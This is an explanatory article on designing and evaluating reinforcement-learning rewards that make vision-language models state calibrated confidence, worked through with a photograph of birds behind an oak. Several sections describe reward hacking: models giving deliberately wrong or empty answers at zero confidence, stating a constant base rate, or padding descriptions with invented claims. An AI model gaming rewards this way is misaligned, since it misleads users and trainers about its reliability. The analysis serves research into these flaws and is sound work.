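# Rewarding calibrated uncertainty in image descriptions

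## What it means for an image description to be calibrated

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Its descriptions consist of visual claims, which are single checkable statements about an object, a colour, a count or a position. A description is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, claims made at 70% confidence should be true 70% of the time. Models often state a count or a detail more confidently than their accuracy justifies. One proposed remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers earn a numerical reward and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. It is difficult to find a reward that favours expressing doubt only when there is reason for it.

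Take a photograph of a flock of birds flying behind an oak in full leaf. Thirty-one birds stand out against open sky. A few wingtips among the leaves show that the tree hides others, and nothing in the picture shows how many. The photographer, who watched the flock come out on the far side, counted 38. A user asks how many birds are in the flock, and a model might answer in any of these ways:

- "There are 25 birds."
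- "There are about 35 birds."
- "There are between 31 and 45 birds."
- "I can't tell how many birds there are, because the tree hides part of the flock."

The flat count of 25 is wrong, since the open sky alone holds more birds than that. "About 35" is a hedge, wording that weakens a claim. "Between 31 and 45" is a range, and the last answer gives a reason for not counting. A model can also state its confidence as a number, as in "38 birds (confidence 40%)". In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) showed two models a real photograph of a flock of more than 100 birds and asked for a count and a confidence percentage. GPT-4V declined to count and gave its confidence as 0%, while Gemini Pro Vision answered "100 (80%)".

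These forms of doubt differ in how easily anyone can check them. Checking percentages requires only a record of which claims were true. A range is correct if it contains the true count, but one as wide as "between 0 and 10,000" is useless to the user, so scoring has to penalize width. "About 35" has no agreed width, so two readers may disagree about whether it includes 38. Declining to give a count implies that the photograph doesn't settle the question, so a checker must first decide whether it does.

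### An ambiguous image and a misperception

The answers "25" and "I can't tell" respond to different difficulties. The tree makes the image ambiguous about the size of the flock. The picture fits 34 birds as well as it fits 38, and looking more closely can't settle which is right. But the photograph shows all 31 birds in open sky, so a model that reports 25 has misperceived them.

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) defines ambiguity more strictly, for safety-relevant images. The image must support two or more plausible interpretations that call for different responses, one of them unsafe, and no visible detail may settle which is correct. The ambiguity must also lie in the image itself, which means it must remain when the user's question is removed and must not depend on missing facts about the user's intentions or permissions. The paper's example is a picture of unlabelled capsules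 that may or may not be vitamins.

When an image is ambiguous, such as when a tree hides part of a flock, a person with perfect sight, a strong model and a weak model should all report the same ambiguity. Uncertainty about the number of birds in open sky depends on how well the observer counts. A model that counts small objects reliably should say 31, while one that miscounts them half the time should say that it does. To do this, its stated confidence must fall where its own perception is poor. A model could learn to recognise occlusion, blur and unlabelled capsules without learning how often it miscounts.

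The literature usually divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, which more data would not reduce, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the right model, which enough data would remove. This division resembles the one between an ambiguous image and a misperception, but does not quite match it. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts missing visual detail as epistemic because gathering more information can reduce it, and produces such cases by erasing from a picture the object that the question is about. The birds behind the oak would be epistemic under this scheme, because a second photograph from the other side would reveal them, but they look aleatoric under Kendall and Gal's, because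 no amount of training data would reveal what the leaves hide in this image. For a reward on descriptions, the useful question is the narrower one of whether a perfect observer could answer from this one image.

Agreement among repeated answers shows that a model strongly favors one answer, but not whether the image justifies that answer. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Visual Semantic Entropy* with an ambiguous picture of a bag, for which a model answers "pouch" every time they sample it.

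A model can also perceive an image correctly and still make an error. It may correctly count 14 birds left of the tree and 17 right of it, then add them up to 32. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) point out in *VL-Calibration* that a single confidence score for the final answer does not distinguish such reasoning errors from errors of perception, so a user who sees a low score can't tell which kind to suspect.

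### Calibration error and AUROC, by hand

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1, the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct with probability *p*. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The model is overconfident at that level if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

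Nobody has enough predictions to test every value of *p*, so evaluators sort them into bins by confidence. Within each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of that gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

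In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this formula, with ten bins, to the confidence that vision-language models state in their answers. An evaluator can also apply it to the separate claims in a single description. Suppose a model makes ten claims about the photograph of the birds and states its confidence in each as a percentage.

| Visual claim | Stated confidence | True? |
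|---|---|---|
| There are birds in the picture | 90% | yes |
| The birds are in flight | 90% | yes |
| A tree hides part of the flock | 90% | yes |
| 25 birds are in open sky | 90% | no |
| The building in the distance is a church | 70% | yes |
| More birds are right of the tree than left of it | 70% | yes |
| The man on the path carries an umbrella | 70% | no |
| The tree is bare | 70% | no |
| One bird sits on the church roof | 30% | yes |
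| A second man stands by the wall | 30% | no |

Six of the ten claims are true. At 90% confidence, the model made four claims and got three right (75%), a gap of 0.15. At 70%, it got two of four right, a gap of 0.20. At 30%, it got one of two right, also a gap of 0.20, but this time the model was underconfident. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the claims gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18.

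ECE discards the direction of the error, so Groot and Valdenegro-Toro add a net calibration error, which keeps the sign of accuracy minus confidence. Here it is −0.06 − 0.08 + 0.04 = −0.10. The negative value means the model was overconfident on balance, with an average stated confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. ECE is still needed because large errors in opposite directions can cancel to zero in the net figure.

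Besides calibration, users need discrimination, the degree to which true claims carry more confidence than false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counted as half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

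The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a true and a false claim. The true claim has the higher confidence in 11 of them, the two tie in 8, and the false claim has the higher confidence in 5. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (11 + 4) ÷ 24, or 0.625, slightly better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so if the model halved every percentage in the table, AUROC would stay at 0.625, while ECE would rise from 0.18 to 0.25. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale.

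Now suppose the model writes "60%" after each of the ten claims. All ten fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6, so ECE is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated on these claims, but its confidence scores don't help a reader decide which ones to check, because every pair is tied and AUROC is 0.5.

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) names what the constant answer lacks: sharpness, the extent to which different stated confidences go with different rates of being right. It also shows how sharpness and calibration combine in the mean squared error, which for stated confidences is the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), averaged over the claims:

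Brier score = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + lack of calibration

A lower score is better, and the score for the table is 0.240 − 0.015 + 0.033 = 0.258. Giving every claim 60% has no sharpness and no lack of calibration, so it scores 0.240, which is better than the model that gave its claims different percentages. Those percentages carried some information, but the penalty for miscalibration (0.033) was larger than the gain from sharpness (0.015). If the model had written 75% where it wrote 90%, and 50% everywhere else, it would have scored 0.225, which is better than the constant 60%.

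The constant answer matters for training because a model can learn to give it. Even an honest, well-informed model shows some calibration error on a finite set of claims. If four claims each have a 90% chance of being true, three or four may turn out true, but never 3.6. The constant answer is less affected by this noise because it puts every claim in one bin. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) argues more generally that, under ECE and the other calibration measures it considers, always stating the base rate does at least as well as telling the truth. Rewarding low calibration error alone would therefore encourage a model to write "60%" after every claim. The Brier score discourages this because it is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

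### How a reward changes what a model writes

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next words, or pieces of words, and sampling one at each step. The same photograph and question can therefore yield a definite count on one run and a hedge on the next. Reinforcement learning scores these answers and adjusts the model's parameters so that the word choices behind high-scoring answers become more probable. This can only change how often the model writes what it already sometimes writes, and doesn't explain to it what doubt is.

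Many of the training experiments on images use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a text-only model that solves mathematics problems. For each question GRPO samples a group of answers and scores each one. It then converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

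Suppose the group is the four answers about the flock, and a reward gives 0 to the flat 25, 1 each to the hedge and the range, and 2 to the answer that declines. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The flat count gets an advantage of −1.41 and becomes less likely, while the declining answer gets +1.41 and becomes more likely. The hedge and the range get an advantage of 0, which pushes their probability neither up nor down. GRPO keeps the change small by capping the effect of any single update and penalising the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

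If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes, and the model learns nothing from that question. If a model answers "25" on every run, GRPO has no expression of doubt to reinforce, however large the reward for one would have been. Some trainers therefore start by fine-tuning the model on written examples of the kind of answer they want to score. In its basic form, GRPO also applies one advantage to every word of an answer, so a long description with nine true claims and one invented umbrella becomes more or less likely as a whole. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step separately.

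The simplest source of reward is a reference answer. Xiao and colleagues use one in part of their reward, which is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This works for "how many birds are in open sky?", where 31 is correct, but it works badly for the size of the flock. The photographer's figure of 38 is true, but a model that has seen only the photograph can only guess that number, and this reward would count the guess as correct.

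Open-ended descriptions rarely have a reference that covers every claim, so trainers use a judge, a model that checks another model's output. A judge can check each claim separately. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) uses a language model to split captions into atomic propositions ("He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three) and a vision-language model to decide whether each one is true or false given the image. A judge can also mark the caption as a whole, as in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026), where it is prompted to give marks from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with a further mark for asserting things that are not visible. The completeness mark is needed because a caption can avoid almost all errors by saying almost nothing.

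A judge is also a model and can miscount birds. If it counts 33 in open sky, training will push the describing model towards 33, even if that is wrong. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) had people check a sample of 350 of their judge's verdicts and found 98.3% agreement. This is reassuring about judging short answers against a known correct answer, but less so about judging a paragraph of description against the image alone.

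The judge also needs a rule for doubt, which determines whether a model learns to report ambiguity in the image or weakness in its own perception. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) instructs its judge to treat "possibly A" or "A or B" as an error when the image clearly supports a specific answer, and to accept it when the image is truly ambiguous. Under this rule, "I can't tell how many birds the tree hides" is acceptable, but "possibly 31 birds in open sky" is an error. The second answer may be honest if the model counts badly, but the rule depends only on the image, so a model with poor perception loses reward for admitting its doubt. Encouraging that admission requires a reward that compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

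## Theory: which rewards make honest confidence pay

If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, admitting doubt never raises the score. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to there being 38 animals in the flock behind the oak. Answering "38" earns 0.1 points on average, while "I can't tell" earns 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, if a grader gives only 0 or 1 and always gives 0 for declining, then declining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are correct. This is because some answer has a chance of earning the point, while declining has none.

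Vague answers earn no reward either. In the paper's example, a model asked for a date can earn the point with "September 30" but not with "sometime in autumn", even if it only knows the season. The reward also ignores how sure an answer sounds, so "38" and "definitely 38" earn the same, and it doesn't correct a model that already overstates its confidence.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks for language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, so developers who tune their models to these benchmarks are rewarding guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

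### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious repair is to make errors cost something. Let a right answer earn 1, declining earn 0 and a wrong answer lose L. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L, and declining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then averages p − L(1 − p) by answering, which is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). With L = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with L = 3 when it is more than 75% likely. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of having counted the birds in open sky correctly, giving its count under L = 1 scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so it should answer. Under L = 3 the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should decline.

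*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces the rule to work by Chow in 1970. Kalai and colleagues apply it in reverse, picking a threshold t and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. (For 75%, their text prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They also want the question to include the threshold, because otherwise a model has no information about how cautious to be.

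Some trainers instead keep the penalty at 1 and vary the reward for declining, r, which makes the threshold (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small text-only models this way on multiple-choice medical questions and found that behaviour can depend sharply on r. The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, got 47% of the questions right before training.

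| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B declined | Qwen-3-4B declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's jump comes where the threshold passes its average accuracy of 47%. The formula predicts this for a model whose confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Such a model should answer every question while the threshold is below its average accuracy and none once it is above. Qwen, which started at 67.5% accuracy, changed more gradually. At the highest setting it still answered 58% of the questions and got about 82% of those right, so its confidence must have tracked correctness to some extent. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are imprecise.

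A model may not follow a threshold stated in its prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train a text-only model by stating a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each question and applying the matching penalty. As training went on, the model became more cautious and made fewer errors overall, but its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve when the stated threshold was higher.

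Treating "I don't know" as one more answer to reinforce can also stall training. Under GRPO, a model that has come to decline every time gets the same reward on every run, so it no longer receives a signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for declining that depends on how often the model's attempts at the question succeed. The reward is 1 when all attempts fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed, so declining an easy question is penalised as much as getting it wrong.

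Even when a threshold works, the user learns only whether the model's confidence was above or below a set level, such as 75%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each fixed penalty trains only one such operating point. A count that is 60% likely to be right may be good enough for someone who needs a rough idea of the flock's size, but not for someone filing a wildlife survey. If the model states a percentage, each of them can decide whether to use the count.

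### A reward for the stated number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward that pays for the answer and for the confidence together. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and then a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is the usual mark for correctness minus the Brier score:

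R = z − (c − z)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

Both parts of their theorem follow from the last form. The term (c − p)² penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when c = p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

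Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to its count of 31 birds. If it states 0.40, it earns 0.16 on average. If it states 0.95, it earns 0.9975 when right and loses 0.9025 when wrong, which averages to about −0.14. Stating 0.80 earns zero on average, and any confidence more than double the true probability earns a negative reward on average. If the model also assigns 25% to a count of 30, reporting that count honestly would earn only 0.0625 on average, so the model should answer 31.

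Without the first term, an honest answer would receive −p(1 − p) on average from the Brier penalty, which is −0.24 for the count of 31. A model could avoid that loss by writing "two million birds (confidence 0%)", which is certain to be wrong but perfectly calibrated, so it receives no penalty. When Damani and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind on a text-only model that already answered questions well, its accuracy fell to zero because it wrote empty or trivial answers at confidence 0.

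The weight k on the Brier score also matters. An honest answer earns (1 − k)p + kp² on average. With k = 2 this is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so for hard questions a deliberate error at confidence 0 again earns more than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and show that the Brier version prevents it only when k is at most 1.

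RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe weight, which gives the model only a weak incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct count from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under right-or-wrong marking. Raising it from 80% to 85% adds 0.0825 under RLCR. A trainer whose model rarely counts large flocks correctly might prefer a smaller k, which still rewards honesty but gives the model a stronger incentive to improve on those counts.

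RLCR is equivalent to a weighted average of the penalty scheme over many thresholds. Tan and colleagues show how to build a reward for stated confidence from such an average. Stating a confidence of 0.40 then amounts to answering at every threshold below 40% and abstaining at the rest. If the weight on threshold t is 2(1 − t), their formula gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This is exactly the RLCR reward. Other weights give other rewards that encourage honest confidence, some of which penalize slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, whereas RLCR penalizes both equally.

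### Why the logarithmic score can pay for wrong answers

The logarithmic score is a well-known alternative to the Brier score. It gives ln c to a right answer and ln(1 − c) to a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Both values are zero or negative, and confident errors get large penalties, such as −4.6 for a wrong answer at 99% confidence. This score is also proper, so it would seem to work just as well alongside a reward for correctness.

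It doesn't. With z plus the logarithmic score, an honest answer earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3 this is about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns 0, since ln 1 = 0. The honest answer earns more than the deliberately wrong one only when p is above about 0.65. When p is below roughly 0.27, an honest answer earns less as it becomes more likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.23, but one with a 27% chance earns −0.31.

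This happens because the reward penalizes right answers given at low confidence. Suppose a model says "31 birds (confidence 1%)". If the count is wrong, the model loses 0.01. If the count is right, it gains 1 for correctness but loses 4.6 for its low confidence, a net loss of 3.6. A model that honestly reports such low confidence therefore scores higher when its answer is wrong.

Damani and colleagues state the general condition that, at every confidence level c, the mark for correctness must be at least as large as the scoring rule's penalty for a right answer minus its penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1, so a mark of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no finite mark is enough.

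This condition is usually shortened to "bounded", which is slightly too strong. Tan and colleagues include a reward that gives c to a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) to a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches 1, yet the reward encourages both honesty and accuracy, because a right answer always earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Unlimited penalties harm the incentive when they fall on hesitant correct answers, not on confident errors.

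Scaling reduces the incentive for deliberate errors under the ordinary logarithmic score but doesn't remove it. If a correct answer earns 5 instead of 1, or equivalently if the logarithmic term shrinks to a fifth, the honest answer beats a deliberate error when p is above about 0.02, but some very hard questions fall below that. Clipping, which forbids extreme confidences, can remove the incentive completely if the reward for correctness is large enough. If the model may state only values between 1% and 99%, the logarithmic scores for a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence differ by at most ln 99, or about 4.6, so a reward of at least 4.6 for correctness is enough. With a reward of 1, a deliberate error at 1% still loses only 0.01, while an honest answer at 30% loses 0.31. For clipping to work with a reward of 1, the trainer would have to confine stated confidence to between about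 27% and 73%, which would rule out most of the useful values.

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction on a deliberately hard text-only guessing game. The model received between zero and five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also write an invalid answer with confidence 0. When trained with the logarithmic score, it wrote the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. With the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

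On HotpotQA, a set of text questions that require combining facts from several passages, the same researchers found no such collapse. The logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for the Brier version. The researchers suggest that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. Tan and colleagues report that on practical datasets, models exploit flawed rewards selectively, by giving up on some of the questions. Image descriptions contain many claims, some easy and some hard, so a model trained with the logarithmic score could honestly describe whether the oak is in leaf but write nonsense about the exact size of a large flock.

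### From the best reply to the trained model

These results describe what a model would write if it maximised the reward perfectly. Training does not always push a model towards this. In GRPO, for example, dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a reward that favours honest confidence into one that favours overconfidence.

Suppose two replies in a group of two make the same claim, one at 80% confidence and the other at 90%, and claims of this kind are true 80% of the time. Under the Brier score, the bolder reply does better by 0.03 when the claim is true and worse by 0.17 when it is false. On average it does worse by 0.01, so training should favor the honest reply. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference into +1 for the better reply and −1 for the other, so the rare large loss no longer outweighs the frequent small gains. The bolder reply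 now gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, an average of +0.6, and training makes it more likely.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this bias for larger groups and a logarithmic reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports it in training runs with text-only forecasting models, under both Brier and logarithmic scores. Standardising the rewards made the forecasts too extreme but left their accuracy about the same. Damani and colleagues leave the division out of their training. Anyone who applies their reward to images with a standard GRPO program would need to do the same for the theorem to be a reasonable guide.

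Calibration is also harder to train when the model starts out overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, for an overconfident model that tends to be more confident in its correct answers, the change that most improves accuracy partly opposes the change that most improves calibration. An update towards correct answers also favours confident ones, which raises an average confidence that is already too high. This is consistent with RLCR's theorem, which describes where the reward is highest but does not establish whether a given training run will get there.

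### When the writer chooses the claims

All of this assumes that the model must answer a single question. When it writes a description, the model instead decides which claims to make and how many. The consequences below are derived here from the formulas above; neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues prove them.

Suppose a judge scores each claim separately, the reward for a description is the sum of those scores, and a claim left unsaid scores 0. If a claim has probability p of being true and the model reports that confidence honestly, the Brier penalty alone gives it −p(1 − p) on average. This is negative unless the claim is certain, so the model does best by leaving out every claim it isn't certain of. RLCR instead gives an honest claim p² on average, which is positive whenever the claim has any chance of being true, so the model does best by continuing to add such claims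 indefinitely.

A modest change is to subtract a fixed penalty b for each claim. An honest claim then earns p² − b, so it is worth making only if p exceeds the square root of b. With b = 0.25 the threshold is 50%, and with b = 0.49 it is 70%. The penalty does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so stating p remains the best policy. The table applies this to six claims a model might make about the photograph.

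| Possible claim | Chance it is true | Brier penalty only | RLCR | RLCR with b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are birds in the picture | 99% | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| A tree hides part of the flock | 95% | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| The distant building is a church | 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 31 birds are in open sky | 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| The man on the path carries an umbrella | 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
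| A bird sits on the church roof | 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| All six claims together | | −0.81 | 2.63 | 1.13 |

With the Brier penalty alone, the empty description earns 0, which is more than any of these claims would earn. With plain RLCR, all six claims add to the reward, and the model could invent more. A hundred different guesses at 10% confidence would together earn 1.00, slightly more than the near-certain claim that there are birds. Such a description could be perfectly calibrated but tedious to read. With the cost, the best description contains the first three claims and earns 1.62.

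Deducting 0.25 per claim doesn't deter padding with claims that are certain but redundant. "There are more than five birds", "there are more than six birds" and "there are more than seven" are all certain, so each earns 0.75 after the deduction, although together they add almost nothing. A judge would have to count such claims as one, or the trainer would have to give claims different values. Suppose a claim has value v, and stating it with honest confidence p earns vp² − b, where b is the deduction. The model should then make the claim when p exceeds the square root of b/v, so quadrupling a claim's value halves the confidence needed to make it. This is sensible for a user who cares a great deal about one detail, but it requires someone to set the values.

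Other ways of combining the scores replace this problem with another. If the reward is the average score per claim, adding a claim helps only if it scores above the average so far, so the best description contains only the surest claim, such as "There are birds in the picture." Marking the whole description right or wrong has a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues extend their framework to open-ended text by counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they say it would be more natural to consider degrees of error. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only a 60% chance of all being true. With a penalty of 3 for an error, a model should decline to give that description, although nine or ten of its claims would probably be right.

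A trainer can also fix the number of answers the model gives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extend RLCR to text-only models that list a set number of answers to one question (three for medical diagnoses), each with its own confidence. They also reward the model for keeping its answers distinct. Their reward adds up the marks for correctness but averages the Brier penalties, so if the model could choose the length of the list, it could raise its reward by adding answers it knew were wrong. One honest answer at 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average. Adding an absurd answer at confidence 0 leaves the correctness total at 0.5 but halves the average penalty, so the pair earns 0.375. For images, the equivalent would be a fixed list of questions about each picture. This would make the confidence scores easier to train, but it would no longer teach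 the model what to mention in a free description.

### Judges' errors and images without an answer

In the theorem, z records whether a claim is true, but in training it records whether the judge accepts the claim, so the reward would calibrate the model's confidence to the judge's verdicts. If a judge reverses the correct verdict 10% of the time at random, a claim that is 95% likely to be true has an 86% chance of acceptance, and the model earns the most reward by stating a confidence of 0.86. Random errors like this would make the model understate its confidence in its best claims. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If the judge reliably counts 33 birds in open sky, the highest-scoring reply under RLCR is "33 birds" with a confidence near 100%.

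Tan and colleagues also assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. The number of birds in open sky meets that assumption. The size of the whole flock meets it only because the photographer counted 38 on the far side. If 38 is the reference, a model that sees only the photograph might give that number an 8% chance. Under RLCR the honest reply is "38 birds (confidence 8%)", which earns 0.0064 on average. That reply is calibrated, but it earns more than "I can't tell" if declining earns 0. Honest guesses always earn a positive reward on average under RLCR, so the reward alone never trains a model to decline. Adding a reward of b for declining would train it to decline when its confidence is below a threshold, which would again be the square root of b.

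The stated 8% also does not show why the model is unsure. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that their problem does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives 38 an 8% chance because of the leaves gets the same reward as one that gives it 8% because it counts badly. Nothing in the reward encourages the model to tell the user which is the cause, although the user could take another photograph if the problem is the leaves, or ask someone else to count if it is the model's counting.

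When there is no photographer to ask and nobody knows whether the unlabelled capsules are vitamins, z has no true value, and the trainer must make one up. If the labels come from people who were told to choose, and 70% of them write "vitamins", the best stated confidence is 70%, which is a forecast of what labellers will say. Suppose instead that the judge accepts any reading the picture supports. Puri and colleagues allow several correct answers in this way, for instance when more than one diagnosis fits the symptoms, and the confidences in those answers need not add up to 100%. A model could then earn full marks with "vitamins (100%)" and "prescription medicine (100%)". Those figures would be right as estimates of which readings are plausible, but they could badly mislead a user who took them as the chance that the capsules are safe.

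Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their framework. They define an error only in terms of the prompt and the response, so the framework can't cover a question whose correct reading depends on context the model never sees.

The scoring rules can still handle an ambiguous image if the model claims that the image is ambiguous. For example, "The tree hides part of the flock, so the total can't be read from this picture" is true or false of the photograph, regardless of how many birds the photographer counted. The model can state its confidence in this claim, and RLCR will reward it for doing so honestly. To score the claim, the judge needs a label for whether the question can be answered from the image, which is different from the reference answers that most training sets contain.

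## Tests of released models: how sure they sound and how often they are right

To test a released model's calibration, researchers usually show it an image, ask a question with a known answer, and ask it to rate its confidence as a number, typically a percentage. The models get no further training, so the results show which behaviors a reward for calibration would have to change.

### Hard photographs and early vision models

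Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ran an early test of this kind in December 2023, on GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, both long since superseded. Their test set, Japanese Uncertain Scenes, includes the flock of more than 100 birds described earlier. Its 39 photographs come from a private collection, so the models could not have seen them in training. The questions cover what the pictures show, where they were taken and how many objects they contain. Some are traps, such as one that asks for the number of pieces of sushi in a picture that contains only drawings of sushi. For several crowded scenes, the ideal response in the answer key is to make no prediction and state 0% confidence.

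The two models were right about equally often, but Gemini sounded much surer.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (points) | Net calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 51.2% | 62.6% | 11.3 | −11.3 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0% | 88.4% | 38.4 | −38.4 |

Both models have a negative net error, which indicates overconfidence. It is equal in size to the ordinary calibration error, which is possible only if neither model was underconfident in any confidence bin.

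GPT-4V's better score may come partly from questions that it declined at 0% confidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro treat such a reply as perfectly calibrated, since it has no chance of being right. That is reasonable when the question asks for the size of a flock that nobody can count. But a model that declined easy questions at 0% confidence would look just as well calibrated. The same loophole applies to an answer like "two million birds (confidence 0%)".

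They also asked GPT-4V and Gemini for counts as 95% intervals, ranges that should contain the true count 19 times out of 20. The paper prints five intervals from each model, and none of the ten contains the true count. For a display of 201 pieces of sushi, GPT-4V gave 155 to 159 and Gemini gave 155 to 165. For a picture of five octopuses, both models gave a range from 1 to 1.

The form of the request also affected the range GPT-4V gave. When asked for a mean and a standard deviation for a photograph of 23 lamps, it answered 24 and 3, which implies a 95% range of roughly 18 to 30. When asked for the range directly, it answered 12 to 22, which excludes the correct count. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro used only six counting questions for this experiment and present it as a proof of concept.

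*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) took the idea further by testing three old models, GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, on pictures damaged with digital noise, blur or JPEG compression at five levels of severity. If a model's confidence reflects how well it can see, its confidence should fall as the picture gets worse. The test had 36 everyday questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, with the hard questions and counting tasks taken from the Japanese photographs. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

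On the everyday questions, each model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy at every level of every kind of image damage. Accuracy slipped as the damage increased, while confidence stayed fairly steady. On the hard questions, the gap widened more clearly. In one example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added a little noise, it reported nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. Given one blurred version of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude said the bridge was at Lake Como. It stated at least 60% confidence for every version of the photograph.

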